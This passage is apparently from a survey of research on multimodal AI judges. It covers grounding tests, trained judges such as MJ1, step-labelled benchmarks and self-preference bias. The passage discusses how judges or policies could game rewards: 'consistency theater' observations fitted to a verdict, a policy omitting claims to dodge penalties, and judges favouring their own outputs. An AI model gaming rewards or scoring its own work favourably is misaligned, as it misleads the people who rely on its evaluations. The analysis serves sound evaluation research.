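A judge could learn to give a low score whenever the image is black or off-topic, even if it can't count the cars on a train. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, use a more demanding test. They make one visual claim false in a written chain of reasoning about an image, then edit the image so that the claim becomes true. For example, if the false claim is that a four-car train has six cars, they edit the photograph to show six. A judge that checks the claim against the image should then change its verdict.

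Their Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when the image file is merely re-encoded. A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0, and one that always follows it has a VGS of 1. They also measure how often the judge, given the original image, scores the correct text above the false one. A judge that ignores the image would score the correct text higher at most half the time, if the wording doesn't reveal which text is correct.

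| Judge | VGS | Detects the error in the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a BD of 0.86 without thinking and 0.91 with thinking when *MM-JudgeBias* gave it an unrelated image. The two tests use different images and measures, but the contrast suggests that a model's ability to notice an off-topic picture does not reliably predict its ability to check a detail.

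A low VGS has its own ambiguity, because a judge that reads images may overlook the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision had a VGS of 0 although it detected the false claim in the original image every time. Khanbayov and Kurban call this a false alarm: an evaluator who saw only the VGS would reject a judge that does use the image. Under their assumptions, the share of cases in which the judge reads the original correctly but misses the edit is

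$$(\text{detection rate} - \mathrm{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap is 0.17. Re-encoding accounts for about 0.03 of it and missed edits for the remaining 0.14.

This reasoning assumes that the true and false texts are equally plausible without the image. If the inserted claims sound odd, a judge could detect all of them without seeing the image, and Llama's perfect result would not show that it used the image. Repeating the test on the same texts without the image would check this assumption, but 22 questions are too few for a firm conclusion in any case.

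Judges could also learn to recognise the alterations themselves. A judge that gave the lowest score to every altered input would have a perfect BD. Comparing altered inputs with harmless edits made with the same tools guards against this. When Khanbayov and Kurban used such edits instead of re-encoding as the comparison, VGS changed by an average of only 0.025 for eight judges and by 0.040 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so traces of editing had little influence on these judges. The risk is greater for a judge trained on alterations, such as the one that Park and colleagues trained to penalise false visual details. Like a reward model trained on POVID, it needs testing on errors made in some other way.

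Even when a score drops after an edit adds a real error, the cause may be something else, such as an awkward sentence left by the edit. *Vision2Code* (2026), which tests models that write code to reproduce an image, partly checks for this. Each altered image contains one targeted error, and judges grade several categories separately. In one example, a wrong chemical symbol reduced the score for chemical symbols from 5 to 2. The test would be stricter if it also required scores in the other categories to stay unchanged.

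A judge's written explanation provides more direct evidence. Khan and colleagues had another model check whether explanations mentioned any mistake, and found that judges sometimes noted an error without lowering the score. They did not test whether the noted error was the inserted one. Gemini wrote a short description of each error when it altered an answer, so they could test this by comparing the existing descriptions with the judges' explanations.

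## Judges that must check each claim against the image

Pairwise accuracy counts a verdict as correct whatever reason the judge gives for it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a text-only example. A user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, each within 100 characters. One response kept to the limit, while the other exceeded it and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the better response, but only o3 checked the lengths and noticed the missing name, while o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". Human experts gave four reasons for their preference; o3 matched three and o3-mini matched none.

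The team's measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' reasons that appear among a model's top five. Each of the model's reasons can match only one of the experts', so a single vague remark can't count several times. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The best models reached only about 0.4, but a perfect score is impossible because some cases have seven expert reasons, and a model's five can match at most 5/7 of them. A model also gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts didn't list.

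A judge can reach the right verdict while accepting a false statement. In one case from *Judging the Justification* (2026), a judge preferred the right response mainly for its presentation and called the other response's wrong result correct.

To detect this in judgments about images, a benchmark would have to record the claims in each answer, the part of the image that supports or contradicts each claim, and the error that makes one answer worse. For the train photograph, the record would contain the claim "six cars", a box around the cars, and the correct count of four. An evaluator could then see whether the judge rejected the answer because of the count or its length. The box helps catch a judge that guesses the count is wrong without looking at the image.

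### The five stages of MJ1

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, trained a judge to write much of this record before it gives a verdict. They start from evidence that MLLMs pay less attention to an image as they write more text. An ordinary judge reasons first and gives its scores last, when the image has the least influence. MJ1 describes the images at the start and refers back to the description later:

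1. **Observations:** MJ1 describes the image in the prompt and any images in the two answers.
2. **Claims:** It lists the checkable claims in each answer, such as "the train has six cars".
3. **Verification:** It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the observations.
4. **Evaluation:** It compares the answers on criteria chosen for the task. Questions about images have seven, including accuracy, clarity and depth.
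5. **Scores:** It gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The verification stage depends on the written observations, so if they leave out the number of cars, MJ1 has nothing to compare the claim with. MJ1 also receives both answers before it describes the image, so it may copy a detail from one of them, much as GPT-4o copied a wrong number into BIRCH's anchor text. An answer that contains a false claim can also still win on clarity and depth.

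### A reward for reversing the verdict

MJ1 is a trained version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open MLLM that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. It first learned to imitate sample judgments and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}.$$

The format reward is worth up to 0.2. The correctness reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and the consistency reward is 1 if the verdict reverses when the answers swap positions.

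The training program tests for reversal by swapping the answers and relabeling the observations, claims and verification to match. It deletes the evaluation and scores, and MJ1 writes them again. If MJ1 first gave answer A an 8 and answer B a 5, it must now prefer B to earn the reward. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the model picked A about twice as often as B, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards it picked them almost equally often.

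With perfect formatting, a correct verdict earns 2.2 points if it reverses when the responses are swapped and 1.2 if it doesn't. For a wrong verdict, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The consistency reward therefore discourages position bias, but it does little to test the observations, because MJ1 reuses them after the swap. If MJ1 miscounted the cars the first time, the same wrong count supports its verdict in both orders.

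### How much the results show

The five-stage prompt helped somewhat even without training. On 500 pairs from each of two MMRB2 tasks, it raised the original model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning. If the runs were independent, each gain would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same pairs for both prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the 1.7-point gain on multimodal reasoning could easily be chance.

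After training, MJ1 scored 77.0% on the whole of MMRB2:

| Judge | Making images | Editing images | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within sampling error, but matching it with such a small model is impressive. MJ1 leads on judging image generation and editing, which account for 50,000 of its 70,000 training examples. It also gained 16 points on mixed text and images, for which it had no dedicated training data. These results don't separate the effect of the five stages from that of the training, which would require a second judge trained on the same data but not required to follow the stages.

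Kumar and colleagues also tested whether consistency depends on the image. They gave the untrained model the five-stage prompt with the real images, images from other pairs, or a grey square. Verdicts reversed properly most often with the real images and least often with images from other pairs. Accuracy fell close to chance with either substitute. They suggest that a wrong image leads the model to make accurate observations of the wrong scene, which conflict with the claims, while a grey square leads it to invent observations that may happen to fit.

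This is good evidence that the untrained model's observations depend on the image. The drop in accuracy is less informative, because the untrained model was not far above chance and because the answers in image editing are also images. The test also does not show what MJ1 learned in training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could earn the consistency reward through "consistency theater", by writing observations that agree with its verdict but do not come from the image. They think this is difficult because the judge must write its observations before its verdict.

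That order offers limited protection when the judge has already read the answers. It could pick the answer with four cars based on wording alone, write "four cars" as an observation, and mark the claim as consistent. If that pick is right, it earns the full reward. Repeating the image test on the trained MJ1 and comparing its observations with human descriptions would show whether this happens.

### Extracting the facts without seeing the answers

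Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, avoid this route by having a separate model extract facts from the image and question alone. Their system, EVPV, scores each step of a solution to a problem, such as a geometry question with a diagram. The policy lists the visual claims behind its steps, for example "the radius is 2", and EVPV compares them with the extracted facts. Each claim $j$ gets a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1. The reliability of a solution with $M$ claims is approximately their geometric mean:

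$$r \approx \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Big)^{1/M}$$

Support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a reliability of about 0.20, whereas their ordinary average is 0.60. One badly misread fact therefore lowers reliability sharply, which is appropriate when later steps depend on that fact. When reliability is low, EVPV moves the rewards for visual steps towards zero.

The team tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions and 26,950 human-labelled steps. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect steps. With the image, their trained judge scored 67.5% when given the extracted facts, 62.1% without them and 59.8% with scrambled facts. Without the image, it scored 54.9% with the facts and 48.2% without them. The judge used both the image and the facts, and scrambling the facts lowered its score more than removing them did.

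Supplying the facts also raised the scores of six general-purpose MLLMs, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. Those gains must come from showing the judges the facts, because the reliability adjustment only multiplies a reward by a positive number and so can't change whether a step is judged correct. The adjustment can affect which solution wins a best-of-N comparison, but it also weakens the penalty for a visual step that the judge rightly rejected. A policy could avoid the adjustment by leaving a claim off its list.

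### Benchmarks that label each step

The choice of measure matters on VisualProcessBench because most steps are correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) counts 16,585 correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral steps. Without the neutral ones, a judge that accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of about 41% but an accuracy of

$$\frac{16585}{16585+7691} \approx 68.3\%.$$

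*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports its overall result as micro-F1, which equals accuracy if the paper pools both labels in the usual way, so its overall score is not comparable with EVPV's.

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 12 tasks with 12,634 questions, built from 1,000 chains of reasoning. An open reasoning model wrote the chains, and three volunteers with PhD-level training checked and corrected them. GPT-4o then inserted errors into some of the steps, so the labels are based on which steps it changed. In eight tasks, the judge marks each step as sound or faulty. Faults include invented objects, wrong attributes, calculation errors and confusion between images.

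GPT-4o averaged 62.4% on these tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with 63.4%, measured by an F1 score that gives more weight to the rarer label. GPT-4o scored 73.7% on general errors but only 48.2% on spatial ones, such as placing an object at the wrong end of the picture. Its score on general errors may be higher because it wrote them. It also did worse on longer chains.

In two further tasks, judges must explain or correct an error, but Ruan and colleagues grade the results by comparing them with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's explanations won 74.1% of these comparisons. A win means that an explanation looked better than GPT-4o's, which may have been wrong.

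Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *VISCO*, used mistakes that models had made on their own, and collected human explanations of them. Three computer science students labelled 5,604 steps and each wrote an explanation for every faulty one. Of 1,143 solutions with a correct final answer, 179 contained a faulty step, so a benchmark that checked only final answers would have missed almost 16% of them. The overall score combines F1 for final answers, steps and explanations:

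$$\mathrm{VISCore} = (F1_{\text{answer}} \times F1_{\text{step}} \times F1_{\text{explanation}})^{1/3}$$

A judge that finds faulty steps but can't explain them scores poorly. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4o scored highest among the judges at 52.4, while trained people scored 86.5 on a sample. Judges struggled more with mistakes about the image than with mistakes in reasoning, and they tended to accept faulty steps. Their scores rose by up to 13.5 points when they listed the details to verify and then returned to the image for each one. Unlike MJ1, this method lets the judge look for a detail that an initial description would have missed.

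Programs can replace most of the human labour. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the SVIP benchmark, for which GPT-4o mini wrote code to answer visual questions and turned each block into a sentence of reasoning. Each of the 5,509 test steps has three labels. "Relevance" records whether the code ran, "logic" whether it passed automatic tests, and "attribute" whether another model confirmed what the code had recognised in the image.

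GPT-4o averaged 64.6% accuracy, but it scored 82.2% on relevance and only 56.8% on attributes, the label most directly about the image. The best judge that Gao and colleagues trained scored 92.3% on relevance and 58.9% on attributes. The average therefore overstates how well judges check images. The automatic labels were 83% similar to manual ones, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

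### Labels for claims and regions

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to recording the evidence itself. *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) introduces AGITA-Bench, a set of 600 image-text pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, split the texts into 8,735 claims, and people rated how well the image supports each one, from 0 to 4. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the claims separately, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. The paper's own 9-billion-parameter judge, also called VisExMEM, did better on whole texts (0.55) than on individual claims (0.45).

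VisExMEM averages its claim scores, which can hide a serious error in a long text. The hardest image-generation prompts contain about 16 claims, so one completely false claim lowers the average by only about 6 points out of 100. The same claim would lower the score far more under EVPV's geometric mean.

VisExMEM was also trained to link its verdicts to boxes in the image. For a true claim, hiding the box had to reduce the judge's confidence more than hiding a random region did. The judge also had to be more confident when it saw only the box than when it saw only the random region. These comparisons test whether the judge uses the evidence it points to, which a written explanation cannot establish.

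*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels visible defects in generated images, such as an extra finger. Models answer four separate questions: whether there is a defect, which part of the picture has it, which box contains it, and what is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 99.4% of the defects but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3% of the defective images. It also reported defects in half of the real photographs, so its high detection rate comes partly from a tendency to answer yes.

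A judge can also score well by never reporting a defect. Half of the 950 images lack the defect in question, so a program that always chose "none of these" for the last three questions would get all three right on 50% of the images. The best of the 20 models scored 47.3%. Benchmarks therefore need to report scores on defective and clean images separately, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### What the labels cost and where they fail

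AGITA-Bench has almost 15 claims per image, and each needs its own rating. To save work, seven annotators rated the same 30 pairs and only one person rated each of the other 570. Agreement on the shared pairs was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.56 for claims), so many of the single ratings are probably debatable. Running GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge on AGITA-Bench and eight other benchmarks cost about $650 when it checked each claim separately, compared with $150 when it made overall judgments. The separate checks raised its average score on the eight other benchmarks by 3.6 points, although counting got slightly worse.

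Region labels take even more work. *AGIDefect-4K* (2026) had at least three people outline and describe the defects in each faulty image, but still warns of missed defects and ambiguous areas marked as faulty. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026) uses boxes because they are quicker to draw than exact outlines, and bans vague comments such as "looks wrong". Incomplete labels can penalise a good judge. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), annotators choose "None" either when nothing is wrong or when the fault isn't among the options, so a judge that finds an unlisted fault would seem to have invented it.

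Some evidence can't be marked by drawing a box around part of the image. If a prompt asks for a hat and the image has none, there is nothing to mark. The claim that a photograph was taken at dusk may rest on the light in the whole scene, so hiding any one region would change little. VisExMEM's masking test could then make a well-founded verdict look unsupported. For such claims, a benchmark could mark the whole image as evidence and test the judge with an edited version, such as the same scene at noon.

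Questions of taste are even harder, because pointing to a region of a picture can't prove that it is more beautiful than another. AGITA-Bench leaves these questions out. MJ1 includes aesthetic quality among its criteria, but its verification stage can only check facts, such as whether the colours are bright, not whether bright colours make the picture better. For questions of taste, a benchmark could record how many people preferred each picture and why, without treating the majority's reasons as facts that a judge must find.

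## Judges that favour their own outputs and those of related models

In *MM-JudgeBias*, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the answers to be graded and also served as judges. They tended to score their own answers higher than other models'. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had earlier reported a slight tendency of this kind in GPT-4V. These comparisons don't separate self-preference from quality, since a judge that wrote the best answers should score them highest.

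### Separating preference from quality

Text-only research on newer models shows that raw rankings can be a misleading measure of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers first.

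The team therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference was 0.97 places for Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a judge grades every answer harshly but still prefers its own.

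Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a panel of outside models as the standard. They treat the score that judge $A$ gives an answer as the answer's quality plus the judge's bias. If $\delta$ is the difference in quality between $A$'s answer and a competitor's, and $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, their DBG score is

$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big],$$

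where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, it is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks that answer. The panel's majority verdicts serve as "gold" judgments.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points even though it chose its own answers more than half the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, picked its own answers 50.0% of the time, against 45.5% for the panel, which is a self-preference of 4.5 points despite the even split.

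The standard is only as reliable as the panel, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 text prompts, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the annotators picked the same winner in only 74 cases. The panel is thus better at estimating average win rates than at judging individual comparisons. The score also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of $b = 0.5$ adds about 12 points when the answers are equally good, but only 2 when the quality gap is $\delta = 3$.

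### When guessing looks like self-preference

A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If the gold panel picks that answer 10% of the time, the judge's DBG score is 40 points, even though the judge has no preference. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They concluded that larger models are less biased.

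In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control: they took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost. Any preference that remains after this swap can't be self-preference. On data from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers an average vote of 49.8% and other models' worse answers about 50%, so it was guessing. Qwen2.5-32B made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured itself. It gave its own worse answers an average vote of 22.3% and other models' about 10%.

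Across four earlier experimental set-ups, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The control is imperfect because two losing answers can be bad to different degrees. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compared answers with nearly equal quality scores and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answers. Among 20 text models, it found that strong judges are often no fairer than weaker ones.

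### Philautia-Eval: standardising the scores twice

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, extended this research to judges that see images. Twelve MLLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs, which gave 54,000 captions. All twelve then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as references and once without:

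$$54{,}000 \times 12 \times 2 = 1{,}296{,}000 \text{ scores}$$

The method, Philautia-Eval, averages the scores over the photographs and puts them in a table with a row for each author and a column for each judge. It standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in how strictly judges grade and how widely their scores vary. It then standardises each row in the same way, which removes differences in caption quality between authors. Koyama and colleagues call a model's resulting score for its own captions its philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love.

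Suppose three models, A, B and C, give each other these invented average scores:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Judge A's scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so its 80 becomes (80 − 70) / 8.16 = 1.22. Standardising all three columns gives:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
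|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| C | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

The row for A's captions now has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so judge A's entry becomes (1.22 − 0.82) / 0.58 ≈ 0.71. The other rows work the same way:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.71** | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | **1.22** | −1.22 |
| C | −0.71 | −0.71 | **1.41** |

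The philautia scores, in bold, reverse the order that the raw scores suggest. Judge A scored its own captions 15 points above the average it gave the others' captions, judge B scored its own 7.5 points above, and judge C scored its own equal to the average. But judges A and B both ranked C's captions last, and only judge C ranked them in the middle, so C has the highest philautia score.

### Every model favoured itself, by very different amounts

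All twelve philautia scores were positive, both with and without references. If each score had been equally likely to be positive or negative, twelve positive scores would have had a probability of 1 in 4,096. That is only a rough guide, because all the scores come from the same table, but chance is a poor explanation. The table lists eight of the models:

| Model | With references | Without references |
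|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

With twelve judges, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$, so InternVL's score is close to the maximum. Its rating of its own captions stood out from the other judges' ratings, which were fairly uniform. Most of the other scores changed considerably when the references were removed, some up and some down. A philautia score therefore describes a model only under the grading prompt used.

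One unusual judge can also distort a score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low, with an entry of −3.25. The entries in a row add up to zero, so the other eleven judges averaged about +0.30, and Qwen's entry for its own captions, 0.49, hardly stood out. When Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score rose to 0.93.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. As a judge, it gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their usual average. Gemini may have favoured its own wording, or it may have misread the image again when grading. Having it grade another model's caption with the same mistake would help distinguish these explanations, and Roytburg and colleagues used a similar control.

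### What the standardised scores leave out

A positive philautia score doesn't prove that a particular judge is biased, because a fair judge can get one when other judges are biased. In the invented example, judges A and C treated A's captions identically after the first standardisation. A's score is positive only because judge B put its own captions first, which pushed A's down.

The same problem affects the rankings that Ansari and colleagues collected, where its size can be estimated. If seven judges each move their own answer up by about 1.2 places, each pushes the other seven answers down by an average of 1.2 / 7 ≈ 0.17 places. A fair eighth judge would then seem to favour itself by 0.17 places. The smallest self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured was 0.32 places, so about half of it could come from the other judges' bias. In Philautia-Eval, a larger panel reduces this distortion,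 but dividing by a small standard deviation can enlarge it.

Standardising also removes the units. If judge B's scores in the example had been 85, 85.5 and 84.5, every philautia score would be the same, although its preference for its own captions would be a tenth as large. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, uses a measure that keeps the units. It fits an effect for each author, an effect for each judge and one common premium $\gamma$ for judging one's own work. In a complete square table, $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the other entries:

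$$\gamma = \frac{80+90+50}{3} - \frac{85+60+70+40+60+80}{6} = 73.3 - 65.8 = 7.5$$

On average, the three invented judges add 7.5 points to their own captions. This average does not show which judge is most biased, so it complements the philautia scores instead of replacing them.

Żatuchin applied this measure to older text models that chose between model-written and human-written descriptions. The own-model premium was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the test would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. In this study, the models mostly shared a preference for model-written text rather than each preferring its own.

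Neither method shows whether the majority of judges is right. Nobody rated the 54,000 captions by hand, so if Gemini correctly saw a detail that eleven weaker judges missed, its higher score for its own caption would count as self-preference. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges' scores with human scores. GPT-4o overrated its successor GPT-5 by 0.85 points, more than it overrated any other model, and scored open models accurately or too strictly. Gemini 3 overrated every model, by 0.36 to 1.08 points, so much of its error was general leniency.

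One-sentence captions are also a narrow test. They suit the study of preference because models are free to choose their wording, but they contain little reasoning. A judge might favour its own long explanations more than its own captions because the explanations contain more of its habits. It might also favour them less, because a wrong final answer is easier to spot.

### Why a judge might favour itself and its relatives

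A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so it also assigns its own text a high probability when it later acts as a judge. Earlier text-only studies found that judges give higher scores to text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. Koyama and colleagues propose that MLLMs behave the same way, but their experiment doesn't test this. A direct test would check whether self-preference disappears when a judge compares captions to which it assigns equal probability.

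Text-only experiments offer some evidence that wording affects self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing some words with synonyms also reduced self-preference. Altering an answer affected the judgments of the model that wrote it more than those of judges that hadn't written it, so a loss of quality can't explain the whole effect.

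A judge may need to recognise its own writing to favour it, or familiarity may be enough. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the question as contested. Names seem to matter little. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the models' names is a weak safeguard.

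If familiarity is the cause, judges should also favour models that resemble them, and there is some evidence of this in the captions. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision all use a Qwen language model, and nine of the twelve standardised scores they gave each other were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30).

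Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared parts and training data cause this favouritism. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, the component that passes image features to the language model, and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. These facts fit the pattern, but nobody trained versions with and without the shared parts to see whether the favouritism changed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. Their full training data is not public, so the cause is unknown.

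The best experimental evidence on training data comes from text models. When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data, self-preference fell in both. Shared training may have given the models similar preferences. If so, two such judges may look fairer to each other's outputs only because they now favour the same kind of answer.

### A panel of judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy is Pomms, a weighted combination of several judges' scores. An algorithm adds judges one at a time, and a simple regression sets their weights so that the combined score matches human ratings of captions. The main version uses GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2.

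The table shows how well the judges' scores agree with human ratings on two caption benchmarks (Kendall's tau, where 100 is perfect agreement in rank order), and the philautia score without references:

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 54.1 | 54.6 | 3.03 |
| Panel of three | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
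| Panel of five | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

The panel of three, which leaves out LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek, agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on both benchmarks. Koyama and colleagues chose the panel of five for their detailed analysis because its philautia score was closest to zero, although this panel did worse than GPT-4o on Flickr8k-Expert. Adding a sixth judge raised the score to 0.52, so a larger panel isn't always better by this measure.

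InternVL gave its own captions an advantage of 3.03, which the panel of five reduced to 0.34. LLaVA-OneVision's self-preference of 1.83 became a score of −0.90 under the panel, so the panel rated that model's captions lower than most individual judges did. That may be a correction or a new bias, and only a comparison with human ratings of the same captions could show which.

A score near zero is also a modest achievement, because Philautia-Eval compares the panel with the individual judges, and an average of several judges will usually be near the middle of the group. If all twelve judges overrated the same kind of caption, the panel would overrate it too and could still score zero. The results on Nebula and Flickr8k-Expert are better evidence because they compare the panel with people.

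A panel dilutes a bias that only one member has, but not one that all its members share. If one of five equally weighted judges adds 10 points to its own captions, the panel's score for them rises by only 2. If three related judges each add 10 points to those captions, the score rises by 6. Pomms includes two judges with Qwen language models, as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which favour each other. Its weights can correct for such overlaps only if their effects appear in the human-rated training captions. The shared preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found could remain even in a panel of unrelated models.

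Running five models for every caption also takes more compute than running one. Koyama and colleagues suggest training one small model to imitate the panel. That would take less compute, but the small model would learn any bias the panel's models share along with their better judgments.

### One model as author, labeller and candidate

Self-preference matters even more when a judge helped build the benchmark that tests it. GPT-4o helped write the answers for VL-RewardBench's 318 reasoning pairs and drafted their labels. It scored 6.3 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on those pairs, but lower in the other two categories.

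Because reviewers checked the drafts against the answer key, GPT-4o's preferences could have little effect on pairs with only one correct answer. A judge that favours its own wrong answers would lose points on these pairs. But when both answers were correct, Li and colleagues had the reviewers compare the answers' reasoning while they could see GPT-4o's draft and its reasons, which could have influenced a close decision.

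Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 318 pairs were so close that reviewers kept the draft label. An unrelated judge choosing at random on these pairs would match about 30 of the labels. If GPT-4o repeated its earlier choice 90% of the time, it would match 54. Those 24 extra pairs would add 7.5 percentage points to its reasoning score, more than its 6.3-point lead. GPT-4o could gain these points just by being consistent, even if no answer were wrong and it didn't favour its own writing.

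The published scores can't show whether this happened. GPT-4o may simply have been better at judging reasoning, and its 6.3-point lead on 318 pairs could be partly luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote answers but drafted no labels, scored 62.3% and 58.2%, both below Gemini, so writing some of the answers gave no obvious advantage. A more informative test would score pairs with one correct answer separately from pairs with two, and have new reviewers label the second group without seeing GPT-4o's drafts. If GPT-4o's lead came mainly from the second group and shrank under the new labels, its role as labeller would be the likely cause.

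## Answers and images that advertise their own quality

An answer about a photograph can include a claim that an expert has verified it or that most people agree with it. A generated image can display similar text, such as a "Reference Image" label or a copy of its prompt. None of this is evidence that the answer is right or that the image matches its prompt, but it is still part of the judge's input. Informativeness bias, which Zou and colleagues measured, is a separate problem because it involves extra text about the subject of the question.

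### Text and marks on generated images

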